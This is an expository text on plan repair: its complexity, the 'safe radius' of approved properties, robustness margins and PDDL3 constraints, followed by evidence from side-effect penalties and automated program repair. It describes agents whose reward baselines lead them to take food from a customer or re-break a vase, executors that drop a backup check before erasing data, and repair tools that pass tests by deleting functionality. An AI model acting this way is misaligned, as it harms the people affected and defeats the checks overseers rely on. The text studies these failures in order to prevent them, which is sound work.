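Saetti and Scala's method guarantees the closest repair, but even the best planner ran out of time on about a third of their problems. Faster programs would solve more of them, but complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size, suggests that no program will be fast on all of them. It also shows that having to keep as much of the old plan as possible can turn an easy planning task into a hard one.

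### Easy and hard problems

A problem counts as easy, or tractable, if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one takes longer. For example, it is easy to check that a timetable has no clashes. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such a method. The known methods can take exponential time, which may double with each item added to the problem.

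The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest members are called PSPACE-complete, and they are at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. Tom Bylander proved that planning with facts, preconditions and effects is PSPACE-complete. Planning is hard partly because a plan can be far longer than the description of its task. For example, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Checking such a plan takes a long time but little memory, because the checker only has to store the current state.

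All these labels describe the worst case. An NP-complete problem can have many instances that a computer solves at once.

### Counting the steps that a repair keeps

*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) turns the search for a close repair into the yes-or-no question of whether a new task has a solution that keeps at least k steps of a plan that solved an old task. Finding the repair that keeps the most old steps is at least as hard as answering this question, because a program that always finds that repair can also answer the question for every k.

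Nebel and Koehler count the kept steps in three ways. The "block count" allows new steps only before and after the kept steps, which therefore form one unbroken block. The "sequence count" also allows new steps between them, as long as the kept steps stay in their old order. This is the length of the longest common subsequence. The "order-free count" includes every old step that occurs anywhere in the new plan. (These names are simpler than the originals, MODDEL, MODDELINS and MODMIX.)

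The table applies the three counts to the server move. Its last row is the approved plan with a pause added between copying the data to B and checking B.

| Plan | Block count | Sequence count | Order-free count |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no second copy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| R2: disk for tape | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Late check | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Approved plan with a pause | 3 | 6 | 6 |

R1 and R2 tie because none of the counts penalizes new steps. Nebel and Koehler (1993) explain this choice in an earlier version of *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*. If the old plan is empty, every step of the new plan is an addition, so minimizing additions means finding the shortest plan. Most programs that reuse plans only have to find a working plan, which can be much easier. In the blocks world, a standard test domain about restacking blocks, finding a plan is easy but finding a shortest one is NP-hard.

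The action count does penalize new steps, so by the same argument, finding the closest repair by action count is at least as hard as finding a shortest plan.

### Repair and planning in general

Any method that answers Nebel and Koehler's question can also solve ordinary planning problems, because when the old plan is empty and k is 0, the question becomes whether the new task has a solution. Repair therefore can't be easier than planning in general. This also holds for every restricted kind of planning, provided the same restrictions apply to repair.

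In general, repair isn't harder than planning either. A program can guess which old steps to keep and then guess the new plan one action at a time, storing only the current state, the number of actions so far and its place among the kept steps. This needs only polynomial memory, and by a standard theorem, a systematic search can replace the guesses and still use only polynomial memory. The repair question is therefore PSPACE-complete, like planning. If a restricted kind of planning is NP-complete, so is the corresponding repair question, because choosing the steps to keep adds only one more guess.

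An executor therefore can't quickly work out which steps to keep and then plan the rest. Nebel and Koehler prove that finding the largest reusable set of steps is itself PSPACE-hard, because whether a set is reusable depends on whether some plan can complete it. They use this result to dispute the claim by PRIAR's designers that the program modifies plans minimally. PRIAR chooses which steps to keep in polynomial time, so it can't always choose the largest set unless PSPACE-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

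### Easy planning and hard repair

Nebel and Koehler prove that repair can be harder than planning when planning is easy, a question the general results leave open. Their result holds for both the block count and the sequence count. The proof is abstract, but an example about servers has the same structure.

A company has three pairs of servers. Its approved plan shuts down all six and then turns on four switches, which nobody can turn off again. The company now also wants a log from each pair and several reports. Either server in a pair can supply that pair's log, and each report can run on any of a few named servers. Logs and reports need a server that is still running, and they can start only after all four switches are on.

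Planning from scratch is easy. The executor turns on the switches while all six servers are running and then produces the logs and reports.

Suppose the executor has to keep at least seven of the ten approved steps in their old order. If it keeps any switch step, every shutdown it keeps comes before that step, and therefore before the logs and reports. One server in each pair must still be running then, so the executor can keep at most three shutdowns and four switch steps. If it keeps no switch steps, it can keep at most the six shutdowns. It can therefore keep seven steps only by leaving exactly one server in each pair running, and those servers must be able to run every report.

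Three pairs give only eight combinations to try, but 50 pairs give more than a quadrillion. Choosing one server from each pair so that every report can run is a form of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. In the usual form of that problem, each pair is a statement that can be true or false, and each report is a condition that any one of several statements could satisfy.

The search can be hard even when the old and new tasks differ only slightly. Suppose the new goal is the old goal plus a certificate, which the company can issue only once it has all the logs and reports. The executor shuts down the remaining servers at the end. The two goals differ in a single fact, but keeping as many steps as possible is still NP-complete. Nebel and Koehler say their results also apply when the starting states differ in one fact, which is closer to what happens when a tape drive breaks.

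This example is no longer hard under the order-free count, because the executor can use all ten approved steps by turning on the switches, producing the logs and reports, and then shutting down all six servers. Nebel and Koehler found no kind of task for which planning is easy but repair under the order-free count is hard. In the earlier version, they suggest a reason: in all the easy kinds of planning known at the time, if several old steps could each be added to a working plan, they could all be added together. A program could therefore find any plan first and then add as many old steps as possible. This doesn't prove that no hard case exists. An approver who cares about order can't use this count anyway, because it gives the late-check plan a perfect score.

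### Settling for a repair that isn't the closest

Nebel and Koehler prove that using the old plan only as a starting point, without trying to keep as much of it as possible, doesn't improve the worst case. Suppose a program could always adapt a plan quickly when one fact is added to the goal. One could then solve any planning problem by starting with an empty goal and an empty plan, adding the facts of the real goal one at a time and adapting the plan after each. A goal with 20 facts would need only 20 adaptations. Adapting plans must therefore be as hard as planning, at least when planning is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard. Nebel and Koehler measure speed against the size of the task, excluding the length of the old plan. Otherwise, a program given an enormously long plan could run for a very long time and still count as fast for the size of its input.

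In experiments, however, some programs had planned faster when they reused earlier work. Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau, in *On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy* (2002), set out to resolve this apparent conflict. Derivational analogy stores the decisions that led to a plan and replays them on a new problem for as long as they apply.

In one example of derivational analogy, truck 1 and one package are at A, truck 2 and another package are at D, and both packages have to reach C. In the recorded solution, each truck takes its package to B, where truck 1 picks up the second package and carries both to C. In the new problem, truck 2 is unavailable. The program replays the decisions that take truck 1 to B, finds no second package there, and ignores the rest of the record. A program designed to keep as many steps as possible would send truck 1 to D for the package, bring it back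 to B and continue as before. Derivational analogy isn't designed to do this, so the theorem about cases where planning is easy but repair is hard doesn't apply to it.

Au and colleagues also estimate how much work replay can save. If a planner has b options at each decision and needs d decisions to reach a solution, it may have to search about bᵈ possibilities. If l of the replayed decisions survive in the final plan, the number falls to about bᵈ⁻ˡ. With three options at each of ten decisions, and four replayed decisions that survive, it falls from 59,049 to 729. If none survive, replay saves nothing, which agrees with Nebel and Koehler's worst-case result.

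The estimate leaves out the work of choosing an old case to replay. Nebel and Koehler prove that finding the best match between the objects of an old task and those of a new one is NP-hard. An executor with one approved plan avoids this work, because the plan already names the right servers and drives.

Nebel and Koehler proved that plan adaptation is harder than planning, but only for some tasks and only when the program has to keep as many steps as possible. Later accounts sometimes overstate this result. Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006), for example, write in *Case-based planning* that Nebel and Koehler proved adaptation to be harder than planning. Au and colleagues are right that the theorem doesn't apply to other methods, but those methods don't help an executor instructed to find the closest repair.

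### Limits that make repair tractable

The one-fact result concerns small changes to the task, which can still require large changes to the plan. de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, ask what happens when the repair itself is limited. They look for methods whose running time is at most

f(k) × nᶜ

where n is the size of the problem, k is the quantity that stays small, f is any computable function and c is a constant. A problem with such a method is fixed-parameter tractable. For example, when n is 1,000 and k is 10, 2ᵏ × n is about a million, while nᵏ is 10³⁰.

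In the basic version, the executor keeps the whole old plan and adds steps only before and after it, choosing them from a given list of actions.

| What is small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| The number of added steps | No |
| The number of actions on the list | Yes |
| The number of variables that these actions mention | No |
| The number of values that these actions mention | No |
| Both the variables and the values | Yes |
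| The added steps and the variables | No |
| The added steps and the values | No |

Each "no" depends on standard assumptions of complexity theory, much as the claim that NP-complete problems are hard does. A small number of variables is enough if every variable is either true or false, as in the server example.

The first row matters most for a distance budget. Knowing that a repair needs only five new steps doesn't make it easy to find, because 1,000 possible actions give 10¹⁵ sequences of five steps. A short list of actions makes the search easier, even if the executor may repeat them many times. Each action sets its variables to fixed values, so the resulting state depends only on which actions took effect and the order in which they last did so. Three actions can therefore lead from a given state to at most 16 states, including the starting one.

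The same results hold if the executor may keep any unbroken part of the old plan. Suppose the engineer in the server move allows only two new actions, backing up to a disk and checking the disk. The six approved steps contain 21 unbroken parts. The two actions can lead to at most five states before the kept part and five after it, so the executor has at most 525 combinations to examine. These include both R1 and R2, so the executor might not choose R2 even though the search is short.

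De Haan and colleagues conclude that repair after an execution failure should be tractable if only a few actions are available, for instance because resources are limited. But inserting steps into the middle of a plan remains intractable even if all four quantities are small, because the executor also has to choose where to insert them. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five places out of 1,000. The proof uses a plan whose steps do nothing when their preconditions fail, so it doesn't directly apply to an executor that stops at a failed step.

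Work done in advance can also make planning tractable if the new task differs from a stored one in only a fixed number of facts, according to de Haan and colleagues' account of Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* (2005). A task with 50 true-or-false facts has just 1,275 variants of its starting state in which one or two facts have changed, so a planner could prepare for each of them before the plan runs. The approver could then see which repairs to expect.

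### Closest schedules and closest beliefs

In constraint problems such as timetabling, finding the closest solution can also be much harder than finding any solution. Suppose an organizer has invited 40 people to a dinner and then learns that certain pairs refuse to attend together. Finding a valid guest list is trivial, because an empty list has no conflicts. Finding the valid list closest to the original is NP-hard, because it means finding the largest group of invitees without a conflict.

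Hebrard, Hnich and colleagues, in *Finding Diverse and Similar Solutions in Constraint Programming* (2005), base their proof on the closely related problem of finding the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. They also show how much harder it can be to find the closest solution than to find any solution. A program can use an NP solver to check whether any solution lies within distance d, and halve the range of possible distances after each check. For a timetable of 800 classes, ten checks are enough to find the smallest number of classes that have to move. In general, the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. When finding any timetable is already NP-complete, finding the closest one needs only a few more rounds of the same kind of search, though each round can be slow.

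Belief revision can be harder still. Eiter and Gottlob (1992), in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*, studied revision methods including one by Ken Satoh. Like Winslett's update method, Satoh's compares sets of changed facts, but it compares them across all the starting situations at once. To confirm that a conclusion follows from the revised beliefs, a program has to consider every situation that fits the new information but contradicts the conclusion, and for each one find another situation that involves less change. This search within a search makes the problem complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP.

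*On the Parameterized Complexity of Belief Revision* (Pfandler, Rümmele and colleagues, 2015) describes easier cases. Revision becomes tractable if the old beliefs consist of simple rules, each with at most one conclusion, and the new information has a bounded length. The paper adds that the old beliefs and the new information may have few facts in common, and that revision is then also tractable if each is easy to test for contradictions separately. A report that one tape drive has failed might well have such a small overlap with an inventory, since it mentions few of the inventory's facts.

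Revision can be practical even when its worst-case complexity is high. In *On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change* (2020), Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues represent an agent's ranking of situations as an ordered list of formulas. To revise the beliefs, a program finds the first formula in the list that is compatible with the new information. This again takes a logarithmic number of questions to an NP solver. With modern solvers, their programs revised large sets of beliefs in a reasonable time.

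### What an executor can guarantee

An executor told to find the smallest fix may not be able to in the time available, however well it is built. If it stops early, it may have a working repair but no proof that it is the smallest.

Checking that a repair fits a distance budget is much easier than checking that it is minimal. A reviewer can simulate the repaired plan, confirm that it reaches the goal and count its changes in time that grows modestly with the plan's length. To confirm that no closer repair exists, the reviewer has to rule out every closer plan or trust a program to have done so. An approver who needs others to be able to verify compliance should therefore set a budget instead of asking for the smallest change. If the executor finds no repair within the budget, it should report whether it proved that none exists or ran out of time.

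Nebel and Koehler conclude that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only when dropping a planned step causes problems of its own, for instance by breaking a commitment. An approved plan usually meets this condition, since every changed step may need another review. But trying to preserve steps can increase computing time instead of reducing it.

The theorems don't establish how often hard cases occur. Bylander found that modifying a plan for a similar task is, in a sense, more efficient on average than planning afresh. But Nebel and Koehler doubt his assumptions, one of which is that the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the average number of preconditions and effects. Saetti and Scala's experiments had mixed results. Evidence from manufacturing is more promising. Some factories write the production plan for a new part by editing the plan for a similar one, and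 Nebel and Koehler accept that this saves a great deal of work, because similar designs lead to similar plans in that setting.

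## Whether a close repair keeps what was approved

An executor that finds the closest repair may still end up with one the approver would have rejected. In the server move, the engineer was counting on having two checked copies of the data when the executor erases A. R1 is the smaller change by action count, but it makes no backup and so breaks this approved property. R2 keeps the property by replacing the tape with a disk.

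The engineer accepted the erasure because the data would survive the loss of any one copy. R1 breaks that property, even if B then runs for years without trouble. R2 stays within what she approved unless she also had a reason to want tape, such as storing it in another building.

A plan can break the property without dropping any steps. Suppose the tape drive works and the backup succeeds, but another job then occupies the drive and delays the tape check. If the executor erases A first and checks the tape later, it follows the late-check plan, which even an action-count budget of 0 permits.

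### The safe radius

The safe radius of a property is the distance from the approved plan to the nearest working plan that breaks the property. If π is the approved plan and φ the property, then

r(φ) = min { D(π, π′) : π′ can run, reaches the goal and breaks φ }

If no working plan breaks φ, the radius is infinite. All repairs within a distance budget b preserve φ exactly when b < r(φ). A budget of r(φ) or more permits at least the nearest working plan that breaks φ, and a smaller budget permits none that do.

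In the server example, if the distance ignores order, the late-check plan is at distance 0, so the radius is 0 and no budget is safe. Distances based on causal links, final states or commitments have the same problem.

If the distance counts insertions and deletions in the sequence, the late-check plan is at distance 2. But the executor can delete just the tape check, which is a single change. The other five steps still run, and A disappears while the tape is unchecked. The radius is therefore 1, so the only safe budget is 0, which allows no changes.

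A disturbance can change the radius because it changes which plans can run. After the tape drive fails, no working plan can include either tape step, so every working plan is at a distance of at least 2. R1 is at distance 2, so the radius is 2. A budget of 1 is safe but permits no repair, and any budget large enough for R2 also permits R1.

Even a small change to a plan's precautions is often unsafe. Later steps seldom depend on a check, a backup or a warning to customers, so the rest of the plan still runs if the executor deletes one. Adding a single step can also do harm, even if the step only reads data. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) describes "trap reads", in which looking something up prevents an AI agent from making a change it needs to make later.

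Redundancy makes the radius larger. Suppose the plan made and checked three tapes, while the engineer still required only two checked copies. There would be four, counting the copy on B. If no single step could spoil more than one tape, the executor would need at least three edits to break the property, so a budget of 2 would be safe.

### Margins that shrink gradually

A distance budget is more useful when each change uses up only part of a margin. Suppose a plan costs $800, the approver's limit is $1,000 and no available step costs more than $50. Four extra steps add at most $200, so a budget of four changed actions keeps the plan within the limit.

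Control engineers have a general theory of such margins. They write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic applies these operators to quantities that vary over time, such as position or temperature. Fainekos and Pappas developed the theory for a closely related language in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). In one of their examples, if a signal falls below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals meet this requirement, but one barely does, and a little noise makes it fail.

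Fainekos and Pappas define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment:

ρ(s, s′) = sup over t of d(s(t), s′(t))

The robustness degree ε of a signal that meets a requirement is its distance from the nearest signals that don't. Every signal closer than ε to it also meets the requirement. The robustness degree is the continuous counterpart of the safe radius, but it can be smaller, because the nearest signal that breaks the requirement may be one the real system could never produce.

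Suppose a robot cart must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the shelves in a warehouse. Its clearance c(t) on the approved route never falls below 0.8 metres, so its margin is

ε = min over t of (c(t) − 0.5) = 0.3 metres

A pallet then blocks part of the route. The repaired route keeps the cart within 0.2 metres of its approved position at every moment. This brings the cart at most 0.2 metres closer to a shelf, so it still has at least 0.6 metres of clearance. Any budget below 0.3 metres is safe for the shelf requirement. If the cart must also stay a metre from a walkway, and the approved route leaves 1.1 metres, the margin for both requirements together is only 0.1 metres, so the repair might bring the cart too close to the walkway.

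The exact robustness degree is often hard to calculate, so Fainekos and Pappas also give an estimate that never exceeds it. The estimate takes the smallest margin for "and" and "always", and the largest for "or" and "eventually". For example, if a signal stays at 0 and must always be either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1, its true margin is 2, but the estimate is 1. For requirements that use only "and" and "always", such as the cart's, the estimate is exact.

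*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a small change in the signal reduces the margin by at most a proportionate amount, if the quantities in the requirement also change at a limited rate. Clearance meets this condition, but the existence of a checked tape does not, because deleting one step changes it from true to false.

The distance ρ treats every delay as a change of position. If the cart follows its approved route at one metre per second but starts five seconds late, it can be five metres from its approved position, even though its clearance from the shelves is unchanged. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) uses time robustness, a measure of how far a signal can shift in time and still meet a requirement. A similar measure would suit the late tape check. If the approved schedule has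 the check finishing at 2:00 and A being erased at 2:40, the check can slip by almost 40 minutes without violating the property.

### What a nearby plan inherits

The best argument for staying close to an approved plan is that approvers can't write down everything they relied on. A plan made from scratch meets the written requirements but may meet the unwritten ones only by luck, while a repair with few changes keeps most of the steps that met them before.

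*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about places where people live and work. People easily forget to tell a robot what not to do, because their surroundings already suit them. If a room contains an unbroken vase on the way to the door, its occupants have probably been walking around it, so the robot can infer that they care about the vase even if nobody has mentioned it. An approved plan can hold the same kind of information, because the people who wrote and reviewed it may have included precautions without recording why.

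In the server move, staying close to the approved plan can preserve the tape backup. Suppose the tape drive works, but the network link for copying A to B fails before the move begins, and a slower link is available. The shortest new plan copies the data over the slower link, checks B, switches the service and erases A. It omits the tape backup because neither the goal nor any precondition requires one. Its distance from the approved plan is 4. The closest repair changes only the link, at a distance of 2, and keeps the tape backup and its check.

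Keeping a step also keeps any effects that the planner's model leaves out. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, point out that planning models often lack the symbols to represent many side effects. A planner can't count changes to facts missing from its model. But if checking B also sends a report to the security team, a repair that keeps the check keeps the report too.

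This protection is weakest for the steps that the disturbance has made impossible. A planner that minimizes the number of actions replaces a lost step only if the goal or another step needs what it supplied, so it will not replace a precaution whose purpose nobody wrote down. Staying close to the approved plan preserved the tape backup when the network link failed, but it gave the executor no reason to substitute another backup when the tape drive failed.

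### Penalties for side effects

Researchers who train AI agents by reward have tested a similar idea, in which the agent loses reward for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In plan repair, the approved plan is the baseline.

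The choice of baseline can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes it off the belt to stop the customer eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may undo its own work. In a second test, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had not intervened. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by simulating what happens next to catch delayed effects.

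The measure of change matters too. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where S is the set of states and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach state x from state s. In simple grid worlds, this measure avoided the bad incentives they tested for when they combined it with their baseline. It might not separate R1 from R2, however. The second copy matters because B could fail, but if the planner's model has no such failure, the executor can always make more copies from B. The model then shows no options lost.

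Shah and colleagues compared two penalties with their own method, which infers what people want from the state of the room when the robot arrives. They designed the tests to show their method's strengths and limits, and gave it a full model of each environment.

| Test | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the shortest path | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
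| A toy train moves around a track | Breaks the train | Avoids the train | Avoids the train |
| People want apples picked but haven't said so | Picks none | Picks none | Picks apples |
| People want the train kept running but haven't said so | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Replaces the battery |
| A vase stands where people never walk | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

In the last test, people never went near the vase, so their behaviour gave no information about it, but both penalties still protected it. This supports staying close to an existing arrangement by default when the reasons for it are unknown. That default can also cause damage, as when the robot broke the toy train to keep the train's location from changing.

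### When the old steps have become wrong

A disturbance can also make an approved step harmful without making it impossible. Suppose the first five steps of the server move succeed, and then someone accidentally overwrites the tape. The executor can still carry out the only remaining step, erasing A, because it requires only that the service runs on B. Continuing as planned has a distance of 0 but leaves one copy of the data. The safe repair makes and checks a new backup before erasing A, and has a distance of 2.

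Talamadupula and colleagues argue that most unexpected changes in real settings prevent an executor from keeping large parts of the old plan. If so, a close repair offers less than it seems to, because little of the plan can be kept. But they don't give figures, and the timetable repairs at Purdue and Auckland kept nearly everything in place. A close repair probably works best when a disturbance is local and the reasons for the other steps still hold.

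### Protected steps

An approver can mark some steps as protected, so that every repair has to include them. This is easy and doesn't require her to explain why a step matters. If the engineer protects the tape backup and its check, the executor can't choose R1 or R2, because both lack those steps. It has to stop and ask her, even though she would probably accept R2.

Protecting the steps without their order still allows the late-check plan. It also doesn't help if someone later overwrites the tape, because both protected steps have already run. The engineer wanted a checked copy to exist, and the tape steps were only one way to produce it.

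Talamadupula and colleagues warn that strict requirements to preserve old actions can leave no solution, so they use penalties instead. Pozanco and colleagues also prefer penalties to strict requirements when preserving facts, because nobody can know in advance which facts a plan will have to change. But when an approver has made a requirement essential, finding no solution is useful because the executor then knows to stop.

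### Explicit constraints, then closeness

The engineer can instead state the property and let the executor choose the closest repair that keeps it. PDDL, the standard language for describing planning tasks, has allowed such statements since its third version. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) introduced "trajectory constraints", which apply to all the states a plan passes through. For example, "always φ" requires φ to hold in every state, and "sometime-before φ ψ" requires ψ to hold in some state before φ does. These constraints can also express company rules and legal limits that apply to every plan.

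The engineer's property could be

always (if A is erased, at least two checked copies exist)

Under "sometime-before", two checked copies would have to exist at some point before the erasure, but not necessarily when it happens, so if someone overwrote the tape after step 5, the executor could still erase A. The "always" version forbids this. It also forbids the late-check plan, because A would be gone while the tape was still unchecked.

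*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) describes a translation that lets an ordinary planner use the constraint. A fact holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action doesn't make it false. The translator uses this rule to work out what must be true before each action for the constraint to hold afterwards, and adds the result to the action's preconditions. Erasing A then requires two checked copies, a precondition the engineer could have written by hand. Overwriting a tape requires that A has not been erased or that two other checked copies exist, which protects against later actions that would destroy a needed copy.

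The rule for choosing a repair is now

minimize D(π, π′) over working plans π′ that meet every constraint

After the tape drive fails, the executor can't choose R1 because it breaks the constraint. Every working plan must drop the two tape steps and add two steps to make and check a second copy, separate from the one on B, so the smallest possible action-count distance is 4. R2 achieves this, as do some versions of it that make the disk backup later but still before erasing A. Counting each replaced step as one edit breaks the tie in favour of R2, which puts the disk steps where the tape steps were.

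| Method | The tape drive fails | The tape check is late | Someone overwrites the tape after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest action count | Chooses R1 | May erase A first | Erases A |
| Protected tape steps | Finds no repair | May erase A first, unless the order is protected | Erases A |
| Constraint, then closeness | Chooses R2 | Waits or makes another checked copy | Makes and checks another copy |

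PDDL3 also allows soft constraints, which a plan can break for a penalty. If the penalty for having only one checked copy is w, R1 scores 2 + w and R2 scores 4, so the executor chooses R2 only if w is more than 2. If fetching the disk took seven more steps, w would have to be more than 9. With a hard constraint, the executor chooses R2 however long it is, which suits a property that the engineer would not trade for convenience.

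Hard constraints can make planning slower, and specialized methods may help. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies conditions that must be false throughout a plan, such as A being erased while fewer than two checked copies exist. Its planner learns during the search which states make the forbidden condition unavoidable. This often worked better than translating the problem into one without the condition or only rejecting states in which the condition already held. *LexiCon* (2025) uses the same kinds of constraint to automatically check plans written by language models.

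Closeness still matters after the approver has written the constraints, because it preserves other steps whose purposes nobody recorded. It helps less with new steps. Suppose the executor could send the second copy to a storage company instead of a local disk. That repair would also have two checked copies and a distance of 4, so neither the constraint nor the action count would give the executor a reason to choose the disk. If the engineer doesn't want the data to leave the building, she has to add a constraint saying so, or the executor has to ask before using a place she hasn't approved.

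## What software patches show about small changes

Staying close to an approved plan is supposed to protect requirements that nobody wrote down. This is hard to test on plans, but there is better evidence from software. Researchers have built tools that repair faulty programs automatically, and can run a repaired program on new inputs to see what else the repair changed.

### Tests as the written part of an approval

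Most of these tools work from tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. The tool starts with a program that fails at least one test and changes it until it passes them all. Like the written part of an approval, the tests cover only some of the cases that users may depend on. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes every test, and say that a plausible patch "overfits" if it is wrong in other cases. R1, the server repair without a second copy, has a similar fault.

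For example, suppose a short program should report whether a character appears in a string at or before position k, counting from 0. Its loop stops one position too early, so it misses the question mark in "ab?" when k is 2. Two possible repairs each change a single expression. One lets the loop run as far as position k. The other changes the comparison inside the loop, so that the program only checks whether the character it is looking for is a question mark. Both repairs pass if every test looks for a question mark that is really there, but the second makes the program report a question mark in almost any string, even one that has none.

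### Looking for the simplest patch

Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015) proposed in *DirectFix* that simple repairs are less likely than complex ones to disturb correct behaviour. They also expected programmers to accept small patches more readily. Their tool treats a program as a circuit whose parts are variables, constants and operators. Passing the tests is a hard constraint and keeping each existing connection between parts is a soft one, so a solver finds a repair that passes the tests and cuts as few connections as possible. The server engineer's best rule also put the constraint first and closeness second.

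The researchers compared DirectFix with SemFix, an earlier tool that picks a suspicious place in the program and accepts a repair there without considering how simple it is. Each tool worked from at most 50 tests. The researchers then ran most of the repaired programs on a much larger set of tests. The table covers the roughly 45 bugs that both tools could repair.

| | DirectFix | SemFix |
|---|---|---|
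| Average number of program parts added or removed | 2.31 | 6.36 |
| Repairs equivalent to the correct version | 53% | 17% |
| Repairs with a wrong output in the larger collection | 31% | 54% |

The simplest repairs were clearly safer in this comparison, but almost a third of them were still wrong somewhere. The choice of bugs also helped DirectFix, because most had a small correct fix that a search for small fixes had a good chance of finding. Mechtaev and colleagues acknowledge that when a bug needs a larger change, their tool would run out of time before finding a repair. It was slower on small bugs too, averaging 3 minutes 20 seconds on a 135-line air traffic program, compared with 9 seconds for SemFix.

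### Measuring behaviour as well as text

DirectFix's measure can't separate the two repairs of the character search in a useful way if each replaces only one expression. Qlose, a repair tool from 2016, also compares what the programs do while they run. For a test that both the old and the new program pass, the distance between the two runs is

ζ = |M − K| + Σ diff(ηₕ, η′ₕ)

where M and K are the lengths of the runs, and ηₕ and η′ₕ are the line each program has reached at step h and the values of its variables. The term diff is 1 if these differ and 0 if they are the same. The sum stops at the end of the shorter run, and Qlose adds up the distances for all the tests that both programs pass.

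In one test, the program has to find a question mark in "aba?gc". The faulty program finds it after comparing four characters. The repair with the longer loop does the same, so its distance from the faulty program is 0. The bad repair stops after one comparison. Its run is six steps shorter and differs at two of the remaining steps, which gives a distance of 8. It still returns the right answer on this test, as the faulty program does, but no longer gets it by searching the string.

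Qlose first finds the smallest number of expressions that a repair has to change. Among repairs that change only that many, it favours those with short new expressions and runs similar to the original program's. Its developers tried it on 11 programs of four to ten lines, mostly from students, and judged by hand whether each repair matched what the programmer intended. Minimizing the changes in text and behaviour together gave the desired repair every time, within 20 seconds, while minimizing only one of them sometimes gave an undesirable repair. According to *Program Repair* (2022), a survey of the field, other tools also rank patches by both kinds of change.

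The evidence for Qlose is thin because it comes from eleven tiny programs, and the developers decided for themselves which repairs were desirable. The idea is still sound, because a test contains more information than whether the program passed. But Qlose compares runs only on the test inputs, so deleting a function that no test uses adds nothing to the behavioural distance.

### Patches that delete functions

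Deletion turned out to be common. GenProg, one of the best-known early repair tools, deletes pieces of a program or copies them from one place to another until the tests pass. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015).

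| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | Correctly fixed | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

The scripts that tested the patches sometimes checked only that the program had finished without signalling an error, and ignored its output. For 37 of GenProg's 55 reported fixes, no patch gave the correct output on every test.

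Most of the patches that passed removed functionality the tests barely used. Some deleted security checks or opened the program to new attacks. To show how little the tools' elaborate searches had achieved, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or making the program leave a routine early. Kali correctly fixed three bugs, as many as the best of the other tools, and found plausible patches for 27.

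In earlier papers, researchers had asked why GenProg could fix bugs with simple patches when programmers had written complicated ones. Qi and colleagues answered that the simple patches were wrong and the bugs needed the complicated ones. Choosing the smallest plausible patch would not have helped in those cases, because a correct patch had to be larger.

They also added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. This time it found no patches. Either no correct patch could be built from the changes GenProg could make, or its search was too inefficient to find one.

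### Held-out tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured the damage more systematically. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a first programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment's requirements and one that the researchers generated, mostly automatically, from a correct solution. The researchers let GenProg and RSRepair use one set for the repair and kept the other to check the result, a standard method in machine learning.

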